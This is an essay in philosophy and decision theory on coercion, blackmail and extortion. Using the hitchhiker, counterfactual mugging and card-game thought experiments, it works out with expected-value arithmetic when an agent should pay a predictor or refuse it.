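Nozick imagined a slave-owner who beats his slave every day, then proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how he ought to treat the slave. When the two comparisons disagree, Nozick used the course of events that the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. In another case, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands a chore as well. The addict would rather have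 the usual arrangement than no drugs, so Nozick counted this as a threat too.

On this approach, both drivers are making threats if morality requires them to carry a dying man to town for free. Zimmerman objects that coercion is wrong because it takes away someone's freedom, and that we miss this if we explain the wrong by some earlier duty the coercer has broken. He proposes a test that doesn't mention duties, under which an offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer to have started from some other feasible situation and the person making the offer prevents him from being in it.

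Zimmerman illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach and returns the next day to offer him a miserable job. The other, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer before the kidnapper returns. Zimmerman thinks both exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him. By the same reasoning, the driver who drains tanks coerces her passengers, while Parfit's driver at most exploits the hitchhiker.

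Someone can also make a danger worse without causing the accident. In another of Zimmerman's examples, a man removes the life-jacket from a boat, knowing that the next person to use the boat can't swim. The boat capsizes, and he offers to rescue the person in return for their life savings. Zimmerman counts this as coercion.

Which policy is better also depends on whose life-jackets he removes. Suppose a boat capsizes on one trip in a hundred, the savings are $100,000 and a life is worth $1,000,000. If he removes life-jackets only from predicted payers, a payer loses $1,000 a trip on average and a refuser loses nothing, because a refuser who capsizes still has a life-jacket. If he removes everyone's, a payer still loses $1,000 but a refuser loses $10,000. He coerces people in both cases, but refusing is the better policy only in the first.

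Elhauge and Zimmerman can disagree about whether a proposal is improper, and neither account settles which policy is better. Four kinds of driver show this, with the fare due in advance:

| What the driver does | Elhauge | Zimmerman | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the traveller, would otherwise drive on | Warning | Not coercive | Pay |
| Finds the traveller, carries refusers free | Contrived threat | Not coercive | Refuse |
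| Drains predicted payers' tanks only | Contrived threat | Coercive | Refuse |
| Drains every tank, leaves refusers to die | Contrived threat | Coercive | Pay |

The second driver in the table did not create the danger, but she charges for a rescue she would have carried out for free, so refusing saves the traveller $1,000. The fourth driver created the danger and would have left everyone alone if she couldn't charge for rescues, but paying her is still $999,000 cheaper than refusing.

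Zimmerman himself doubts that prevention is always enough. He imagines two prosecutors who charge a man with trafficking heroin and then let him plead guilty to possession. One has a strong case and thinks of the deal only after bringing the charge. The other has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the man into accepting the deal. Both put him in a worse position, but only the second seems to coerce him. Zimmerman suggests that intention matters in such cases, because the first prosecutor would have brought the charge even if he hadn't meant to bargain, and the second would not have. Elhauge treats a person's purpose only as evidence of what they would have done without the threat.

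### A thousand dollars for a drowning child

Larks, a commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, described a bystander who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if you give him $1,000. The bystander didn't push the child in, yet Larks thought this seemed like blackmail. Larks suggested that people call something blackmail when it threatens to leave them worse off than the outcome everyone already expects. People usually expect to be left alone, but when a child is drowning they expect a rescue.

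Another commenter defined extortion in moral terms, as charging for something you should do for less or for nothing. On this view, a wife who demands money for being faithful is extorting it, but one who wants a divorce, and would get one, may accept money to stay. The divorce case also fits Elhauge's test, since the wife is warning her husband about what would happen anyway.

The commenter who tested for blackmail by imagining a victim who ignores incentives applied that test to the pond. Larks would save the child anyway, so a demand from Larks would be blackmail. Clippy, an imaginary AI that cares only about paperclips, would let the child drown, so its demand would be an offer of trade. The commenter noticed that this gives people like Larks a reason to make themselves crueller, so that their threats look like offers. But Larks would make that change only in the expectation that others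 would pay, which is also why the blackmailer launched a machine she couldn't recall.

Suppose that the child's life is worth $1,000,000 to you, and let k be the chance that the bystander lets the child drown if you are a refuser:

- Pay: −$1,000
- Refuse: −$1,000,000 × k

Refusing is better only if k is below 0.1%. If you are only 99% sure that he would save the child anyway, refusing costs $10,000 on average, so paying is better.

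These figures don't measure how wrong the bystander's conduct is. Most people would think worse of a bystander who would let the child drown if he weren't paid than of one who would jump in anyway, but you should pay only the first. You can believe that he owes the child a free rescue and still pay him the $1,000 because he won't provide one.

This is also Elhauge's objection to Nozick's moral comparison. If someone is going to do wrong unless he gets paid, stopping him from proposing a deal doesn't make him behave better. The law could punish him more severely for the wrong itself, but until that deters him, the victim is better off with the deal.

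Courts can change the price after the rescue, which the person at the pond cannot do. In 1849 the crews of three whaling ships found a fourth ship stranded on rocks in the Arctic just before winter and bought its oil for very little. The US Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. The stranded crew had no other buyers, and the rescuers would have made a good profit at the rate salvage law sets when there is no valid contract. The rescuers argued that the owners were still better off than if nobody had taken the oil. Elhauge agrees with the court that this was the wrong comparison, because the rescuers would have taken the oil at the salvage rate.

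The right price is higher if rescuers have to go looking for people. Suppose a driver who patrols the desert spends $800 for every traveller she finds. If courts limited fares to $500, she would stay at home and a stranded traveller would die. Elhauge accepts that a rescuer may insist on enough to cover the cost of searching, because she wouldn't have been there otherwise. But he expects owners to spend too much on avoiding the need for rescue if rescuers can charge almost the full value of a ship's cargo.

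Zimmerman thinks that a drowning man who promises a passer-by his life savings in return for rescue is probably no more bound by that promise than if the passer-by had thrown him in. It doesn't follow that the man should be someone who would break it. If Parfit's driver asked for $200,000, payable on arrival, a traveller who would keep his money because he thought the promise void would be left in the desert.

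## Does the predictor have to be indifferent?

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker wants her $1,000, and the traveller should still be someone who pays her. So the natural explanation for paying Omega but refusing a blackmailer, that only the blackmailer wants money, is not enough.

The best case for the proposal is that Omega has no use for $100, so it has no reason to load the coin, seek out people who will pay, or come back for more. Someone who wants the money has a reason to do all three, and each payment encourages her to continue. An agent should therefore pay those who don't care whether it pays, and refuse those who do. This rule requires no probability estimates, and it gives the right answer in both the original mugging and Mechanical Blackmail.

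Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* doesn't describe Omega as indifferent, though. It stipulates only that Omega is "absolutely honest and trustworthy" and gives it no motive, although Nesov later told a reader that Omega isn't trying to win. Omega's motives are traditionally inscrutable, and in some stories it threatens thousands of lives for an experiment.

### Three kinds of indifference

A predictor could be called indifferent because it doesn't care how the agent fares, because it doesn't care whether it gets the money, or because it behaves the same way whatever the agent's policy is. These three kinds of indifference have different effects on whether the agent should pay.

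A predictor can be honest without caring how the agent fares. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined an Omega that would have explained how to build safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but now asks the agent to murder 15 people. This Omega, the commenter wrote, "remains completely trustworthy, if a bit sick". Conversely, someone who cares about the agent can lie. An aunt might invent a coin toss to teach her nephew not to believe such stories, and he would still lose $100 by paying.

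To see what difference it makes whether a predictor wants the payment, suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail burns every payment she receives. She is merely curious to watch people give in, but she still starts the program only for people she expects to pay. The two policies are worth:

- Pay: −$1,000
- Refuse: $0

These are the same figures as for the greedy blackmailer, so it makes no difference what a blackmailer does with the money. The blackmailer who threatens payers and refusers alike is greedy, and her victims should pay. An agent that followed the proposed rule would get both cases wrong.

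It would also pay a letter-writer in XOR Blackmail who had no use for the money, even though paying would have no effect on the termites.

Whether the predictor responds to the agent's policy matters more, because refusing can't deter a blackmailer who ignores her own predictions. Omega does respond to the agent's policy, since it gives the $10,000 only to people it expects would have paid. If it gave the prize to everyone on heads, or to no one, payers would be $50 worse off than refusers on average, so the agent has a reason to pay only because Omega treats the two differently.

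Even if Omega loaded the coin against payers, paying could still be the better policy. A payer would average more than the $0 a refuser gets as long as the payer's chance of heads stayed above about 0.99%.

### A greedy predictor with an honest game

A fair test of whether greed matters in itself would change only the predictor's motive. Suppose a foundation runs two counterfactual muggings. It supplies the prizes, picks the players at random and tosses a fair coin in public. Gail and Ivan, both perfect predictors who cannot tamper with the game, collect the payments. Gail keeps every $100 and hopes for tails, while Ivan earns a fixed salary and shreds the money.

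- Pay Gail: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Pay Ivan: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse either: $0

A policy's value depends only on probabilities and payoffs, so Gail's greed matters only if it changes one of them. It could change a payoff if the player hated making her richer, but refusing would be the better policy only if the player minded this more than losing another $9,900. Gail's motive also doesn't affect which decision theories recommend paying. After hearing "tails", a CDT or EDT agent refuses both Gail and Ivan, and an updateless agent pays both.

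A real Gail might try to bribe whoever tosses the coin, but that wouldn't show that the predictor's indifference matters. The problem would be the loaded coin, which would be just as bad for players if Ivan were collecting the money.

If Gail, rather than the foundation, paid for the prizes, she would lose an average of $4,950 on every payer, so a purely greedy Gail wouldn't run the game honestly. When a predictor funds its own prizes, its willingness to part with $10,000 therefore matters more than its attitude to the $100.

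### A card game against an opponent

Scott Garrabrant's card game has no benefactor. Alice shows or hides her card, Bob gives a probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. In *Embedded Agency*, Bob also loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. They play only once, and Bob can't read Alice's face because he is in another room, but he is good at working out how she plays.

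Bob does best by stating what he really believes. If he thinks the chance of a high card is q, his expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. If Bob knows Alice's policy, their losses are:

| Alice's policy | Alice's loss, high card | Alice's loss, low card | Alice's average loss | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
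| Show only low cards | $1 | $0 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Show only high cards | $1 | $0 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Always show | $1 | $0 | $0.50 | $0 |

Unless Alice hides both kinds of card, Bob can always work out which one she has. Always showing her card costs her twice as much on average as never showing it. A summary of the game on LessWrong, the forum where Nesov posted counterfactual mugging, mistakenly says that she would do better on average if she always showed it.

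Showing low cards only some of the time doesn't help either. If she shows a share s of them and hides every high card, she loses an average of 1/(2(2 − s)) dollars. She loses 25 cents on average if she never shows a low card and about 33 cents if she shows half of them.

Bob is far from indifferent to Alice's policy, because he loses whatever she saves. Hiding every card instead of showing the low ones saves her an average of 25 cents, or q(1 − q) dollars if a fraction q of the cards are high. Alice doesn't benefit from his taking part either. She loses money whatever she does, so even her best policy leaves her worse off than not playing, as in the punishing game.

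According to the LessWrong summary, Garrabrant prefers this game because counterfactual mugging can feel like an attempt to trick the agent. In the card game, Alice creates the problem herself by trying to keep a secret. Bob hasn't asked her for anything, so she can't blame his motives for her 25-cent loss on a low card.

She does need him to predict her fairly well. Suppose he reads her policy correctly with probability a, and always treats his reading as certain. She then loses an average of 1 − 0.75a dollars if she never shows her card, and 0.125 + 0.375a dollars if she shows low cards. Hiding is better only if a is above 7/9, or about 78%.

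Alice's best policy depends on Bob caring about his money, because that makes him state his honest belief. If he didn't care, he might lazily say "one half" whenever he hadn't seen the card. Alice would then do better to show low cards, since she would lose nothing on low cards and 25 cents on high ones, an average of 12.5 cents.

### When greed is a reason to refuse

In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader claimed to be Omega, said a coin had landed tails, and asked everyone for $100. Another reader replied, "I don't believe you." You can refuse such a request without taking a position on updateless choice, because you have no reason to think anyone would have paid you on heads.

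Suppose that a share r of counterfactual muggings are honest, and that in the rest the predictor stages tails. Paying everyone is the better policy if r is above about 2%, the same threshold as for the designer who approaches people only after tails. Honest predictors ask for money only when the coin lands tails, which is half their games, while cheats ask in every game, so at the threshold only 1% of requests are honest. An updateless agent could therefore be right to pay even if it is nearly 99% sure that the person asking is a cheat.

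A predictor's motive can help the agent tell cheats from honest predictors. Suppose r is 20%, all the cheats keep the money they collect, and only one in 20 honest predictors does. If the agent can see who keeps the money, it can make its policy depend on that:

- Pay everyone: 0.2 × $4,950 − 0.8 × $100 = $910
- Pay only predictors who don't keep the money: 0.19 × $4,950 = $940.50
- Refuse everyone: $0

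If the agent refuses predictors who keep the money, it gives up an average of $49.50 from honest games and avoids losing $80 to cheats. If one in five honest predictors kept the money, refusing everyone who keeps it would cost $198 and save the same $80, so the agent should pay everyone. A predictor's greed is a reason to refuse only when greedy honest predictors are rare enough compared with cheats.

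When the prize is smaller, the agent needs more confidence that the predictor is honest before paying. If an honest predictor asks for $100 and would have paid $150 on heads, a payer gains $25 on average. Paying is then the better policy only if more than 80% of predictors are honest. At those stakes, even weak evidence of greed could make the agent refuse, whereas at Nesov's stakes the evidence would have to be very strong.

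### When paying attracts cheats

The share of honest predictors may also depend on how many people pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that successful bargaining, unlike giving in to extortion, doesn't encourage anyone to harm you. Paying an honest Omega is more like bargaining. But a cheat can tell the same story, so a reputation for paying could attract cheats.

Suppose an agent plays one honest game a year. If nobody knows that it pays, 10 cheats also approach it each year. If people find out, 60 do.

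- Pay in secret: $4,950 − 10 × $100 = $3,950
- Pay and be known for it: $4,950 − 60 × $100 = −$1,050
- Refuse: $0

In this example r falls from about 9% to 1.6%, and paying is no longer worthwhile. A good predictor can recognise a payer without hearing about them, so the agent would gain nothing by advertising its policy. Keeping quiet would help less if the cheats were good predictors too.

Nesov ruled out this problem by stipulating that the agent will never see Omega again and that the agent's answer changes nothing else. Anyone who expects to be asked again should take the problem into account. It helps if the predictor doesn't care about the money, since it then won't run more games just because people have started paying.

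The agent could also offer to destroy $100 in front of the predictor instead of handing it over. If Omega cares only whether the agent would give up the money, it can accept. Cheats who want to keep the money would gain nothing and would go elsewhere, so the agent wouldn't have to find out anyone's motives. The agent would still be vulnerable to someone who enjoyed seeing it lose.

### Agents that can't check the game

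Defenders of the indifference rule have a better case when an agent can't examine the coin, trace earlier winners or find out how a predictor chooses its players. The predictor's motive may then be the best evidence available. A predictor that wants the agent's money will look for tricks the agent hasn't thought of, while an indifferent one has no reason to. Refusing any predictor that stands to gain gives the agent some protection against those tricks, though the agent will miss a few honest games.

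One of these tricks is to promise an enormous prize. Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* discusses a problem in which the promised reward is so large that an agent that maximises expected value accepts an offer that seems worthless. Gwern divides the problem into a flaw in how the agent forms its beliefs and a difficulty about very unlikely but very large payoffs, and proposes a "linear prior" to limit the losses.

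The agent could apply this idea by reducing its trust proportionally as the prize rises. Suppose it thinks 1% of the people who promise $10,000 are honest. Paying them loses $49.50 on average. If it trusted people who promised $1 million just as much, it would expect to gain about $4,900 by paying them. If it thought only 0.01% of those people were honest, it would expect to lose about $50, so promising more wouldn't help a cheat. This protects the agent without requiring it to know anyone's motives, but it has to choose a suitable prior, and refusing everyone who wants the money is easier.

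A good record can reassure even an agent that knows nothing about the predictor's motives. When commenters raised the stakes to murder, one objected that an agent who seemed to face such a request would more likely have gone insane. Another replied by imagining a world in which Omega is familiar and has long kept such promises. According to the LessWrong summary, Yudkowsky argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly asked such questions. People similarly buy insurance from companies that want their premiums, because those companies have paid claims before and courts can make them pay again. But an agent that can't check Omega's record doesn't have that reassurance.

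A defender could also give a moral reason for refusing greedy people. Philosophers have long found it puzzling that blackmail can be wrong when the blackmailer threatens only to do something permissible, such as revealing a true secret. *Blackmail, Subjectivity and Culpability* discusses the view that the threatened act is impermissible, perhaps because the blackmailer intends it to harm the victim, but notes that others strongly criticise the idea that intentions affect permissibility. Even if the view is right, it concerns the blackmailer's conduct, so it gives no reason to refuse Gail, who hasn't threatened anyone. And a victim who refused on principle to enrich the blackmailer who threatens everyone would lose $999,000 more than one who paid.

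The indifference rule also gives cheats a reason to hide their motives. In the earlier example, 20% of predictors are honest and one in 20 of those keeps the money. If half the cheats pretend to have no use for it, perhaps by promising to give it to charity, paying only predictors who seem indifferent is worth 0.19 × $4,950 − 0.4 × $100 = $900.50, while paying everyone is still worth $910. The agent should then also pay predictors who openly want the money, because they are more likely to be honest than before.
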